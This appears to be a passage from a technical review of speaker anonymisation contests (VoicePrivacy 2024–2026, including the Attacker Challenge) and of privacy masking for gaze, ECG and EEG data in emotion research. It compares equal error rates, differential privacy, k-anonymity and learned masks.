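The contests have used three kinds of attacker, who differ in how they use the anonymiser.

| Attacker | Enrolment recordings | Speech used to train the recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Unaltered | Unaltered |
| Lazy-informed | Altered | Unaltered |
| Semi-informed | Altered | Altered |

An ignorant attacker doesn't know that the user has altered the clips. A lazy-informed attacker runs the enrolment recordings through the anonymiser, so both sides of the comparison have the same distortions. A semi-informed attacker also alters a large collection of other people's speech and trains a recogniser on it. Because this attacker knows who spoke each training clip, the recogniser can learn which traces of a voice survive the alteration. The attacker still doesn't know which random choices the anonymiser made for a given clip.

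Attackers can identify speakers much more accurately if they train on altered speech. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that one configuration of an earlier anonymiser, Stream-Voice-Anon, had an EER of 47% against a lazy-informed attacker, which looks like almost perfect privacy, but only 16% against a semi-informed one. Since 2022 the contests have ranked anonymisers by how well they resist the semi-informed attacker. This is also the sensible attacker to assume for an emotion dataset, because a laboratory that shares altered recordings will normally publish how it altered them.

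### Replacing the speaker embedding

Most of the anonymisers in the 2024 contest use voice conversion, which takes speech apart and rebuilds it with a different voice. The oldest baseline, B1, works as follows:

1. One network extracts features that represent the speech sounds, a second program measures the pitch, and another network computes a speaker embedding of 512 numbers.
2. The anonymiser compares this embedding with those of a pool of other speakers. It finds the 200 most different ones, picks 100 of them at random and averages them.
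3. A synthesis network generates new speech from the original sound features, the original pitch and the averaged embedding.

The new embedding still depends on the original one. In *Inference Attacks for X-Vector Speaker Anonymization*, Bauer, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out that the 200 voices most different from a speaker's own can identify that speaker, because two speakers will rarely have the same 200. Their attacker runs recordings of each suspect through the anonymiser and picks the suspect whose altered voice is closest to the target's. This needs no training, and they report that it outperforms attacks that train a recogniser. However, they gave each person one pseudo-speaker for all clips, which the 2024 rules forbid.

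Choosing the new voice without reference to the old one closes this leak, but the sound features and pitch can also identify the speaker. Baseline B5 therefore uses vector quantisation, which replaces each set of sound features with the nearest entry in a fixed list. If two speakers' sounds are replaced by the same entry, small personal differences in pronunciation disappear, and some of the emotion can disappear too.

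Another variant, which doesn't use separate embeddings, cuts speech into short frames and replaces each with the average of the four most similar frames from another speaker. This preserves words and emotion fairly well, but its EER in the 2024 contest was typically no higher than 10%.

### Neural audio codecs

A neural audio codec is a network that compresses sound into tokens, which are whole numbers from a fixed range, and converts them back into sound. Baseline B4 uses one in this way:

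1. A network converts the user's speech into tokens that represent what the person is saying.
2. The anonymiser picks a recording of a pseudo-speaker at random and takes its codec tokens, which represent how that voice sounds.
3. A language model, similar to those that generate text, receives both sequences and predicts codec tokens for the user's words in the pseudo-speaker's voice.
4. The codec converts the predicted tokens into sound.

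The best-known codec entry of 2024 was T10-2, the second entry from team 10, a group from universities in China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It separates the words, the pitch and the speaker's identity inside the codec. It then replaces the speaker's voice with s_anon = α s̄ + (1 − α) ŝ, where s̄ is an average of voices from a pool and ŝ is a random artificial voice. A smaller α makes the new voice more random, which should improve privacy but reduce quality somewhat. The team used α = 0.9 for its first entry and 0.8 for T10-2. To keep the emotion, it trained the codec to reproduce an emotion model's output for every frame.

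### Transcription and synthetic speech

The most radical design keeps only the words of a recording. In T8-1, from Johns Hopkins University, the speech-to-text model Whisper transcribes the clip, and a text-to-speech program reads the transcript aloud. The pitch, pauses, accent and trembling of the original voice cannot reach the output because the transcript does not contain them.

Baseline B3 gives up some privacy to keep more of the speaker's delivery than a plain transcript does. It transcribes the clip into individual speech sounds and measures the length, loudness and pitch of each one. It then multiplies each pitch and loudness value by a random number between 0.6 and 1.4 and synthesises the speech with an artificial voice. B3's EER was 27% in 2024, far below that of T8-1.

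Even a perfect version of T8-1 would leave any identifying words in place. The contest's equal error rates measure only how well the attacker recognises speakers from their altered speech.

### Results of the 2024 contest

The organisers received 36 anonymisers from 13 teams. Of these, 28 reached an EER of 10%, 21 reached 20% and 15 reached 30%. The table shows some of the strongest entries.

| Anonymiser | Design | EER | Word error rate | Emotion UAR |
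|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | None | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| T9 | Voice conversion | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| T10-2 | Codec | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
| T8-5 | Mixture of transcription and voice conversion | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| T30-2 | Transcription with added pitch and emotion | 46.3% | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| T8-1 | Transcription | 49.5% | 3.8% | 30.6% |

Transcription gave almost perfect privacy against this attacker and kept nearly all the words, but the emotion score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Adding information about pitch and emotion in T30-2 didn't restore the emotion. Voice conversion in T9 kept far more emotion, but its EER was 15 points lower than T8-1's.

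T8-5 lies between the two because it randomly chooses either transcription or frame-by-frame voice conversion for each clip. A laboratory could change the proportions to preserve more emotion and less privacy, or the reverse. Tomashenko and colleagues rank T8-5 as the best at preserving emotion among the anonymisers that followed the rules and exceeded 40%.

The average emotion score also hides large differences between emotions. Sadness was the hardest to preserve. With T8-1, B3 and several other systems, the recogniser identified almost none of the sad clips. One voice-conversion entry preserved happiness well but sadness poorly. A laboratory that used one of these systems to anonymise a dataset about depression or grief could lose the emotion it was studying, even if the average score looked acceptable.

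The privacy score for T10-2, which appears to offer the best combination in the table, is unreliable. The rules required the team to alter the attacker's training speech clip by clip, with the same random choices as the test speech, and the team did not do this. A recogniser trained on incorrectly altered speech is a weaker attacker, so the EER of 40.4% may overstate the protection.

The organisers' account of the top category is also inconsistent. They list six anonymisers at or above 40% and say that four followed the rules. They name the exceptions as T10-2 and T12-5 in their results, but as T10-2 and T25-1 in their descriptions. The second version fits better, because T25-1 scored about 49% on emotion and would have beaten T8-5 if it had followed the rules. The T25-1 team had used an emotion recogniser trained on IEMOCAP, the dataset on which the organisers measured emotion. The team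 later replaced it and reported no significant loss in performance.

### The 2025 Attacker Challenge

The attacker in the 2024 contest used the same network and settings throughout. A better-designed attacker might recognise more speakers, so the organisers invited teams to attack seven of the anonymisers: B3, B4, B5 and four of the strongest entries. Teams received altered and unaltered speech, a description of each anonymiser and, where available, its code. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 55 submissions from 11 teams.

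The best attackers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative reduction of 25% to 44%. One team had the best attack on six of the seven anonymisers. It adapted an existing speaker recogniser to each anonymiser's output using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of additional parameters. Another team had the best attack on the seventh anonymiser, T8-5. It trained its recogniser on mixed datasets and used a separate scoring method trained on altered speech.

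In the 2025 results, the best anonymisers still had EERs above 25%, which the organisers call moderate protection. Their 2026 overview gives the leading anonymisers' new rates as above 20% in one place and below 20% in another. Even the largest reduction, 44%, would leave an anonymiser that started at 40% with an EER of about 22%, so "above 20%" fits the 2025 figures.

Attackers have also begun to use clues that most anonymisers leave unchanged, such as rhythm and the length of individual sounds. In the Attacker Challenge, one team used only the text of the clips, but the organisers disqualified its entry because it relied on an undeclared language model. Text may be unusually helpful for identifying speakers in this test if a reader's clips all come from one book and share its names and vocabulary.

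The organisers conclude that separate teams should develop the anonymisers and the attacks, in repeated rounds. An anonymiser's developers have little reason to look for the best attack on their own system.

### The 2026 test

Miao and colleagues pretrained the 2026 attacker on about 9,000 hours of artificially converted voices, and each team then trains it further on the output of its own anonymiser. The minimum EERs are unchanged, but the same baseline anonymisers now have much lower EERs.

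The first 2026 figures were also too high. Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Listen to the Features* that, after teams had submitted their results, the organisers fixed an error in the processing of speaker embeddings and updated the list of test pairs. The final ranking uses the corrected EERs. Kim and colleagues ran the baselines themselves and got a third set of values.

| Anonymiser | 2024 test | 2026 test, first version | 2026 test, corrected | 2026 test, run by Kim and colleagues |
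|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 16.9% | 14.2% | 15.3% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 14.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 21.3% | 17.1% | 18.6% |
| LiveAnon | 32.3% | | | 18.0% |

The drop comes partly from the stronger attacker and partly from a change in the test pairs. In 2026 the organisers added pairs of a woman and a man, which make up about half of the different-speaker pairs. B5 keeps the original pitch, so the attacker should find the speakers in these pairs relatively easy to tell apart. If the scores for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and the attacker always recognises that a woman and a man are different people, the added pairs alone would lower an EER of 34% to about 23%, most of the way to B5's first 2026 result.

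A real attacker would not separate women and men perfectly, so the true effect is probably smaller. The Attacker Challenge, which used only same-sex pairs, shows that better attackers can also achieve reductions of this size. Neither test shows how much each of the two causes contributed to the 2026 figures.

Schneider and colleagues entered an anonymiser that doesn't imitate a pseudo-speaker. It passes speech through a bottleneck that limits each short stretch to one of 65,536 codes, and they trained it to produce sound from which a speech model computes the same features as from the original. The word error rate was only 2.6% and the emotion score 43%, but the EER fell from 11.4% to 8.9% after the correction. The paper still places the system in the lowest category, which requires at least 10%. When the team added a penalty for revealing the speaker, the speech became largely or completely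 unintelligible, with word error rates of 63% or more.

The output also sounds robotic. Three programs that predict how listeners would rate sound quality from 1 to 5 gave it an average of 1.6, compared with 4.1 for the original speech. This may not matter to a developer training software on the recordings, but a laboratory that needs people to listen to the clips and label the emotions could not use them.

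LiveAnon, from October 2026, alters voices during a conversation, with a built-in delay of half a second. It combines a codec with features from a speech-to-text network, taken before the network reduces them to words. Kim and colleagues found that these features contain more information about emotion than those of Stream-Voice-Anon and slightly less about the speaker. LiveAnon's emotion score was 44%, compared with 38% for B5, and their EERs were almost the same. In the test, LiveAnon gave every clip the same person's voice, and the team has not tested whether an attacker could link several altered clips from one speaker.

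In the 2026 multilingual track, the baseline with the best privacy transcribes speech with Whisper and estimates new pitch and timing from the transcript. Its average EER was 40.5%, but its emotion score was 24.8%, no better than guessing, and about one word in five was wrong. The EER was 46% to 47% for French, Spanish and German but only 23% for English. Miao and colleagues do not explain the difference. Since the system discards the original delivery, attackers may be recognising the English speakers from the text they read.

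### Read speech and acted emotion

The contests measure privacy on audiobooks and emotion on the ten actors of IEMOCAP, so T9's EER of 34.5% and its emotion score of 61% come from different people speaking in different ways. An anonymiser might protect calm reading well but leave identifying traces in shouting or crying. Or it might do better on emotional speech, since anger and sadness make even unaltered voices harder to match. The organisers acknowledge the problem but consider IEMOCAP too small to measure privacy.

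The contest's attacker also has to identify each altered clip separately. In an emotion dataset sorted by participant, an attacker could instead average the results from all of one person's clips. If a single clip gives an EER of 41%, and the errors in different clips are independent and follow a bell curve, averaging 25 clips would reduce the EER to about 13%. Errors in real clips partly repeat, so the reduction would be smaller, but the contest's EERs probably still overstate how well anonymisation protects a dataset sorted by participant.

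Outside the contests, Seo and colleagues tested five anonymisers on conversational speech, using NIST's test sets of interviews and other recordings. The anonymisers came from a research programme of IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. When the researchers compared unaltered enrolment recordings with altered clips, PHORTRESS had an average EER of 49.8%, but speech-to-text programs had a word error rate of 70% on its output. VOXLET, the most intelligible system, had a word error rate of 24% and an EER of 28%. The speaker recognisers had not been trained on altered speech, so the EERs would probably be lower against a semi-informed attacker.

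Altered speech can also reveal traits that narrow the search for a speaker. For two of the five systems, a classifier still scored 0.92 and 0.96 at telling women from men, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### What an average error rate hides

An anonymiser can have a high equal error rate (EER) and still fail completely for some people. Suppose an attacker's match scores for ten of 100 participants are far above any stranger's, but the attacker can only guess for the other 90. At a threshold where strangers match with probability f, the attacker misses none of the ten and a share 1 − f of the rest. Setting the two error rates equal gives f = 0.9(1 − f), so the EER is about 47%. This is close to the 50% that guessing alone would give, even though an attacker with a strict threshold could identify the ten people without a false match.

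Averages can also hide differences between groups. In 2024, the codec entry T17 had an average EER of 27%, but the rate was 34% for women and 20% for men. Another entry, T33-2, protected women less than men, with EERs of 24% and 37% respectively.

T8-5 may hide a similar difference between clips. Tomashenko and colleagues describe its setting of 0.4 as the share of clips that go through voice conversion. The other mixtures from the team behind T8-5 had lower settings, kept more emotion and gave less privacy, so the number is more likely to be the share that goes through transcription. Therefore, either 40% or 60% of clips receive only voice conversion, of a kind that typically has an EER of 10% or less on its own. An attacker who could tell which method produced each clip could concentrate on the voice-converted clips.

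The EER also assumes an attacker who tolerates equal rates of false matches and missed matches. A stalker may be willing to check dozens of wrong names, while a blackmailer may act only on a near-certain match.

### Proposed replacements for the EER

Similarity rank disclosure measures how far a recording narrows down a list of candidates. Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, applied it to seven anonymisers from the 2024 contest:

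1. They compared each altered clip with reference recordings of 40 people and ranked the people from most to least similar.
2. They noted the rank of the person who had actually spoken.
3. After repeating this for many clips, they calculated p_k, the share of clips in which the right person had rank k. If the altered voices revealed nothing, every rank would have a share of 1/40, or 2.5%.
4. They converted the shares into bits of information with ε_k = log₂(N p_k), where N is the number of people. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but its results follow this version.)

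The table shows how often a recogniser trained on speech altered by the same anonymiser ranked the right person first. Identifying one person among 40 takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits of information. If the recogniser ranked the right person first in half of all cases, a first-place ranking would reveal log₂(40 × 0.5), or about 4.3 bits.

| Anonymiser | EER | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|
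| Unaltered speech | 4.6% | 56.6% |
| B3 | 27.3% | 12.8% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 12.4% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 7.6% |
| T12-5 | 33.2% | 5.4% |
| T25-1 | 39.8% | 4.9% |
| T8-5 | 40.9% | 4.6% |
| T10-2 | 40.8% | 69.4% |

The two measures mostly agree, except for T10-2. Its EER is almost the same as T8-5's, but the right person was ranked first 15 times as often. Chandra and colleagues attribute the misleading EER to the rule violation, and they suspect that the team had also left the enrolment recordings in the speakers' real voices. If so, the contest's attacker would have compared real voices with altered ones and failed because of the mismatch.

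Chandra and colleagues took both the clips and the references from the same pool of processed speech, so the 69.4% does not show how often an attacker with an outside recording would succeed against T10-2. If T10-2 gave each person one fixed pseudo-voice, that person's clips would match one another easily, whether or not they resembled the real voice. This would explain why the recogniser did better on T10-2's output than on unaltered speech. This result is a serious failure if the clips are supposed to be unlinkable, but it matters less in a dataset that already sorts clips by participant.

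Chandra and colleagues also tried a recogniser that focuses on rhythm, accent and speaking style. When trained on altered speech, it ranked the right person first more often than the standard recogniser did for every anonymiser except T10-2. Their remedy for the EER's dependence on the attacker is therefore only partial, and they stress that any measure can overestimate privacy if the attacker is weak. Their "maximum disclosure" is the value of the most revealing rank, calculated from everyone's clips together, so it does not identify the most exposed participant.

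Other proposals turn the Article 29 Working Party's tests for linkability and singling out into scores that estimate an attacker's chance of success at each. Tomashenko and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation based on these two tests that found larger remaining risks than the EER suggested.

Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues, in *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation*, explain that the choice of recordings determines what an experiment measures. Comparing a person's ordinary speech with an altered clip measures whether an attacker can link the two, for example by matching a clip in a dataset to a public social media account. Comparing altered clips with each other measures whether an attacker can group one person's clips within the dataset. They argue that a score describes one anonymiser against one attacker on one dataset, and is not a fixed property of the anonymiser.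 B5's results, which range from 34% to 17%, support this.

They also recommend that researchers keep two sets of similarity scores, one for same-speaker pairs and one for different-speaker pairs. Others could then calculate a new privacy measure for an old anonymiser without the original audio. To find the people at greatest risk, they would also need the published scores to be marked to show which pairs belong to the same unnamed speaker.

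### Why the organisers keep emotion

The contest's organisers reward teams for preserving emotion, so every anonymiser that succeeds leaves emotion inference possible. They give the example of a call centre that wants an outside company to estimate how angry or satisfied callers are without learning who they are. The organisers also think that preserving emotion, which makes the task harder, will encourage better methods for separating the different kinds of information in speech.

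They consider this generally compatible with European data protection law if nobody can link the emotion to the individual and the emotion does not reveal sensitive health information. The first condition depends on how well the anonymiser works, and the best ones in the Attacker Challenge offered only moderate protection. In the call centre example, the company that collected the calls still knows who made them, so anonymisation protects callers only from the outside company.

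Speech with a low emotion score may still reveal the speaker's emotion. The organisers train the emotion recogniser on unaltered speech, so in this respect it resembles an ignorant or lazy-informed attacker. An attacker could instead train a recogniser on altered speech with known emotion labels, and might recover more than the 38% measured for B5.

Removing the emotion from the audio in a published emotion dataset would defeat the purpose of sharing it. It would also do little to protect the participants, because the emotion labels would remain.

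## Formal guarantees and trials of masking for gaze and physiological data

Voice anonymisers have no formal proof that they work, and tests have shown them protecting identity less well as attacks improved. Some gaze and physiology researchers therefore use methods that mathematically limit in advance what an attacker can learn. Others train a neural network to mask identity and then test it with an attack, as the voice contests do.

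### k-anonymity

A release is k-anonymous if every person in it shares their identifying attributes with at least k − 1 others. A laboratory can achieve this by replacing exact ages with ranges wide enough that each combination of age range and gender covers at least k people. An attacker who knows a participant's age and gender then has at least k candidates and no way to choose between them, so a guess has at most a 1/k chance of being right.

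The limit covers only the attributes that the laboratory treated as identifying. David-John, Butler and Jain (2023) showed this in *Privacy-preserving datasets of eye-tracking samples with applications in XR*, using two eye-tracking datasets that together contain 24 people. When they made only age and gender k-anonymous, an attacker who also used the gaze data succeeded more than 80% of the time for every k tested. When they also made the gaze data k-anonymous, the success rate stayed below 1/k. The same caution applies to *WELD* (2025), a workplace emotion dataset whose k-anonymity check covers participant codes, dates and times.

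Outside knowledge can also weaken the limit. If four participants share an age range and gender, and the attacker knows that three of them were abroad on the recording date, only one candidate remains. K-anonymity also does not hide what a group has in common. If all four reported feeling very sad after a clip, the attacker learns this about each of them without knowing which file belongs to whom.

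### Differential privacy and the Laplace mechanism

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure M that produces a release. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set of outputs O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

Any output is therefore at most e^ε times as likely with one person's data as with someone else's in its place. This factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 22,000 for ε = 10. Suppose an attacker thinks a dataset is equally likely to contain a colleague's recording or a stranger's. A release with ε = 1 can raise the attacker's confidence to at most 73%, but one with ε = 10 could raise it to 99.995%.

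This limit holds even if the attacker already has everyone else's data or gets better software, but it does not prevent emotion inference. If a release shows that people's pupils widen when they are afraid, anyone can apply that finding to a new recording of a participant or a stranger.

The Laplace mechanism is a standard way to achieve differential privacy for a numerical result:

1. The laboratory works out the sensitivity Δ, which is the most that one person's data can change the result.
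2. It draws a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε. The density is p(x) = (1/2b) e^(−|x|/b), and the average size of the number, ignoring its sign, is b.
3. It adds the random number to the result and publishes the sum.

Replacing one person's data shifts the true result by at most Δ. This changes the density at any published value by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε, as the definition requires.

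For example, suppose 50 people rate their stress from 0 to 10. One person can change the average by at most 0.2, so with ε = 1 the published average is off by about 0.2. But if the laboratory publishes one participant's rating under the same guarantee, the sensitivity is 10 and the typical error is as large as the whole scale. The mechanism therefore works much better for averages than for the individual records that make up an emotion dataset.

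### Why long recordings weaken the guarantee

When a laboratory releases several noisy results about the same people, their values of ε add up, a rule called basic composition. One minute of gaze data at 250 samples per second contains 15,000 samples, so even a small ε of 0.01 per sample adds up to 150 for the whole minute. The factor e^150 is about 10^65, which is so large that the formal guarantee provides almost no privacy.

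A tighter calculation, called advanced composition, reduces the total to about 7.4 if the laboratory accepts a one-in-100,000 chance that the limit fails. This still allows a factor of about 1,600. In either case, the noise would make the data useless, because if the horizontal gaze angle can vary over 60 degrees, Laplace noise with ε = 0.01 has a scale of 6,000 degrees.

With less noise, an attacker could average it out, because neighbouring samples are so similar. During a fixation of 0.3 seconds, a 250 Hz tracker records 75 almost identical gaze directions, and averaging 75 independently noisy copies reduces the noise to about a ninth. A developer who quotes only the ε of a single sample therefore greatly overstates how well the person is protected.

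Summarising gaze data reduces the number of values, but those values can still draw on overlapping parts of the recording. *Differential Privacy for Eye Tracking with Temporal Correlations* (2020) uses recordings that researchers had converted into 52 sequences of derived features. Each value summarises a 30-second window, and the window moves forward one second at a time. Neighbouring windows therefore share 29 seconds, and one second of gaze can affect 30 values of every feature. The paper's method works with the differences between neighbouring windows and splits each sequence into chunks before adding noise.

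Liu, Bailey and colleagues (2019) showed in *Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data* that combining people's gaze data into a heatmap of where the group looked does not guarantee privacy. An attacker who has the gaze data of 19 out of 20 viewers can subtract it from the group total to find where the last person looked. Liu and colleagues recommend adding Gaussian noise to the heatmap.

### Gaze methods from 2018 to 2023

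The following results are mainly of historical interest, because the attackers used a small network whose inputs were measurements of fixations and saccades. Eye Know You Too, the recogniser used for most of the laboratory results on gaze, is a stronger test of masking.

In an early trial, *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, Steil and Huang (2018) recorded 20 people reading in a virtual-reality headset and added noise to aggregated gaze features. They reported that the noise prevented re-identification while software could still recognise the type of document. David-John, Butler and Jain (2022), in *For Your Eyes Only*, retested the method on the same dataset and found no noise level that achieved both. Their classifier for telling comics, newspapers and textbooks apart was right 80% of the time at ε = 100 but no better than guessing at ε = 20 (a lower ε means more noise).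 The attacker's success rate at re-identification fell to 6%, close to the 5% expected by chance, only at ε = 2. Each of these values applies to one feature, so releasing all 52 features at ε = 2 gives a total of 104.

Grouping worked better in the same study. The method, called k-same-select, has four steps:

1. Software divides the participants at random into groups of k for each task.
2. It takes the first set of features from everyone who saw the same material and averages it within each group.
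3. It repeats this for the second set of features, the third and so on, keeping the groups the same. If someone's recording is shorter, it repeats their last set.
4. It releases the averaged sequence k times, once for each group member.

With k = 8, identification accuracy fell to chance in all seven datasets, including one in which the attacker had identified all 18 people before masking. The document classifier was still right at least 72% of the time.

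Averaging gaze within groups would probably remove more useful information from an emotion dataset than it did from the reading data. Everyone in a reading group read the same document, so averaging their gaze kept the information about the document's type. People who watch the same sad clip can feel differently, and averaging would blur those differences. The laboratory would also have to group the emotion ratings, because an attacker might recognise someone by an unusual series of them. With k = 8, the 43 participants in egoEMOTION would form only five complete groups, leaving about five distinct recordings of each task.

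Other methods mask the gaze positions themselves. Kaleido does this while a headset streams gaze to an app. It compares each new position with the last one it sent. If the two are close, it usually sends the old position again, and otherwise it sends the new one with added noise. Its guarantee limits how well anyone can distinguish two streams that differ by at most *r* degrees within a window of *w* samples. With two-second windows and ε = 1 per window, the total ε over a minute can reach 30. The guarantee covers where someone looked but sets no limit on the risk of re-identification.

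The 2023 study by David-John and colleagues compared Kaleido with two methods that create synthetic gaze. One applies grouping to the parameters that describe each fixation and saccade, then generates new positions from the averages. The other generates a new version of each fixation and saccade from the person's own data, and releases it only if at least k − 1 other people could plausibly have produced it. If d₁ is the data of the real person, d_j that of another person and y the synthetic event, the condition is

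1/γ ≤ Pr[y = M(d₁)] / Pr[y = M(d_j)] ≤ γ

This property is called plausible deniability. A larger k or a γ closer to 1 gives more privacy.

The team tested all three methods on 30 people who watched videos in a headset while doing four activities, such as searching for something. The attacker trained on the masked dataset and then tried to recognise people from unmasked recordings.

| Method | Setting | People identified | Activity recognised |
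|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | | 28.0% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic gaze from groups | k = 2 | 9.7% | 61.8% |
| Synthetic gaze from groups | k = 8 | 7.5% | 29.1% |
| Synthetic gaze with plausible deniability | k = 4, γ = 1 | 9.2% | about 72% |
| Kaleido | ε = 1, w = 200, r = 10° | 6.0% | 69% |
| Guessing | | 3.3% | 25% |

Kaleido's accuracy may depend heavily on head movements, which the activity classifier also received and Kaleido did not mask. An attacker could use them too. Lowering ε did not reliably improve privacy in the test. With half-second windows and the same *r*, the attacker identified 4.0% of people at ε = 5 and 9.3% at ε = 1.

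The software for plausible deniability checks each fixation or saccade separately, so the check does not limit what hundreds of them reveal together. The method also leaves fixation durations unchanged.

The best method depended on the task. On another dataset, software predicted where people would look a tenth of a second later, with an average error of 4.3 degrees without masking. The error rose to 5.4–6.5 degrees with grouping and 6.8–9.1 degrees with plausible deniability. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023), a survey, concludes that only grouping kept the errors small on this task. However, the test provides little evidence about privacy, because the attacker could do no better than guess even before masking.

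A headset maker can also withhold raw gaze data from apps. David-John and colleagues attribute this recommendation to *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (2021), and call restricting access the most practical defence against re-identification. Restricting access rules out apps that need the raw signal and does not help a laboratory that wants to publish recordings.

### The 2025 autoencoder trial

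Aziz and Komogortsev took a different approach, with no formal guarantee. Their mask is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The idea is that the compressed version keeps the general shape of an eye movement and loses the details that distinguish one person from another. The mask works as follows:

1. Software reduces GazeBase recordings from 1,000 to 250 samples per second and cuts them into short pieces. (The paper gives the length as 64 milliseconds in one place and 64 samples, four times as long, in another.)
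2. An encoder compresses each piece into 32 numbers between −1 and 1.
3. The mask adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to these numbers.
4. A decoder reconstructs the gaze positions from the noisy numbers.

The team trained the autoencoder on 186 people and tested it on 105 others. The attacker used Eye Know You Too, retrained on masked recordings at each noise level. The masked enrolment recordings came from one session and the masked test recordings from a second session on the same day. This attacker is equivalent to the semi-informed attacker in the voice contests.

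| Masking | Equal error rate | Rank-1 identification rate | Error in predicting gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 81.9% | 1.82° |
| Compression only | 23.8% | 34.3% | 1.17° |
| Compression and noise, σ = 0.1 | 30.8% | 14.3% | 1.33° |
| Compression and noise, σ = 0.2 | 38.9% | 10.5% | 1.41° |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.95% | |

With the strongest mask, the attacker identified about 11 of the 105 people, down from 86 before masking. Guessing would identify one. Compression alone accounts for two thirds of the fall in the identification rate and about half of the rise in the equal error rate.

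Compression does not always protect people this well. In their lensless-camera experiment, Vimalkanth and Mitra also trained a bottleneck of eight numbers to estimate gaze. It nearly doubled the gaze error, to 13.9 degrees, but the attacker still identified 91.8% of people. This may be partly because all the images of each person came from one session. A laboratory would have to test its own autoencoder before relying on compression.

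The GazeBase mask changes where the eye points but not when it moves. Aziz and Komogortsev suggest that reaction times and similar habits may explain why the attacker still did better than guessing. The trial does not show how much an attacker would gain from recordings made over an hour or more, which many emotion datasets contain for each participant.

The team measured usefulness by training software to predict gaze 60 milliseconds ahead. Masking lowered the average error because it reduced the largest errors, which occurred during saccades, but predictions for most samples became slightly worse. These results are weak evidence about emotion recognition, because the stronger settings blur brief saccades and small fixations that an emotion recogniser might need. The mask also doesn't cover pupil size, which predicted emotion better than gaze direction did in egoEMOTION. If a laboratory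 published unmasked pupil recordings alongside masked gaze, an attacker could still use the pupil data.

### Masks for heart and brain signals

Masks for heart signals can use the fact that different parts of a heartbeat serve different purposes. According to Ki, Park and colleagues (2026), in *REAN*, most of the identifying information is in the tall spike of each beat, while diagnosing an irregular heartbeat depends more on the rhythm and the smaller waves. Their network adds a small correction to each eight-second piece of an electrocardiogram (ECG). During training, it minimises

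L = L_task − L_identity + D

where L_task is the error of a diagnostic classifier, L_identity is the combined error of classifiers for identity, gender and age, and D measures how much the signal has changed. Each term also has a weight. The minus sign rewards the network for making the attackers fail.

*NeuroPriv* (Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy, 2026) applies a similar method to brain signals (EEG). Its encoder receives 17 features, such as signal strength in different frequency bands, and the product of every pair. The encoder learns to preserve the difference between resting and doing mental arithmetic, while three opposing networks are trained to infer gender, age and identity from its output. After training the encoder, the researchers tested it with new attackers trained on its output.

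| Signal and mask | People | Identified before | Identified after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, learned correction | 186 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| ECG, Gaussian noise | 186 | 96.4% | 5.8% | 0.998 | 0.616 |
| EEG, learned encoder | 36 | 69.2% | 20.6% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| EEG, Gaussian noise | 36 | 71.8% | 59.4% | 60.8% | 60.2% |
| EEG, eight features removed | 36 | 71.8% | 51.8% | 60.8% | 60.8% |

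Random guessing would identify 0.5% of people in the ECG test and 2.8% in the EEG test. The ECG task score measures how well a classifier separates types of heart rhythm, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The EEG task score is accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

In both trials, the learned mask hid identity better than noise did and hardly affected performance on the task. However, the ECG attackers in this test had trained only on unmasked signals. An identification rate below chance suggests the mask steers these particular classifiers towards wrong answers, which is easier than removing the identifying information. Ki and colleagues report that the protection also held against other recogniser designs and after several kinds of denoising, although the stronger denoisers recovered some information about gender and age.

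The same study reports that an earlier masking method appeared to work because it reduced the accuracy of its built-in identity classifier, but a separate classifier still correctly identified 88.2% of the masked recordings.

The ECG mask preserves the rhythm, so if a smartwatch also recorded the session, its maker could probably still match the gaps between beats in the two recordings.

The EEG results also need careful interpretation, because Gomasta and colleagues divided the data differently when testing the learned encoder and the simpler masks. Before masking, attackers inferred a person's age group with 78.9% accuracy in the encoder test and 32.2% in the test of simpler masks, where guessing gives 33.3%. Attackers may have done better in the encoder test because they recognised people from their training data and already knew their ages. If so, the fall in age accuracy to 46.7% after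 masking mainly shows that the encoder made people harder to recognise.

An autoencoder can mask both gaze and EEG recordings. In *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) report that their autoencoder made people substantially harder to re-identify from EEG, while the altered signals remained useful for software that detects sleep stages.

*Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that EEG masks that add a small disturbance to the signal reduced the average accuracy of inferring three private attributes (identity, gender and experience with brain-computer interfaces) from 62.25% to 35.70%. The second figure may be close to chance, since guessing would average about 34% if the test included 54 people and two options each for gender and experience.

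Formal guarantees are harder to achieve for these signals. Sadiq and Toorani (2026), in *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, added Gaussian and Laplace noise to features from patients' EEG. They separately calculated how much Laplace noise would be needed for a formal guarantee covering a patient's full set of features. Their results with the noise they added therefore don't show how useful the data would be under that guarantee.

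None of these heart and brain trials tested emotion recognition after masking. Their tasks included diagnosing heart rhythms, detecting mental arithmetic and classifying sleep. A mask that preserves heart rhythm may also preserve some signs of stress, since stress changes the heart rate. But a network trained to keep only the difference between rest and arithmetic may discard the difference between fear and sadness.

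### Choosing between a guarantee and a learned mask

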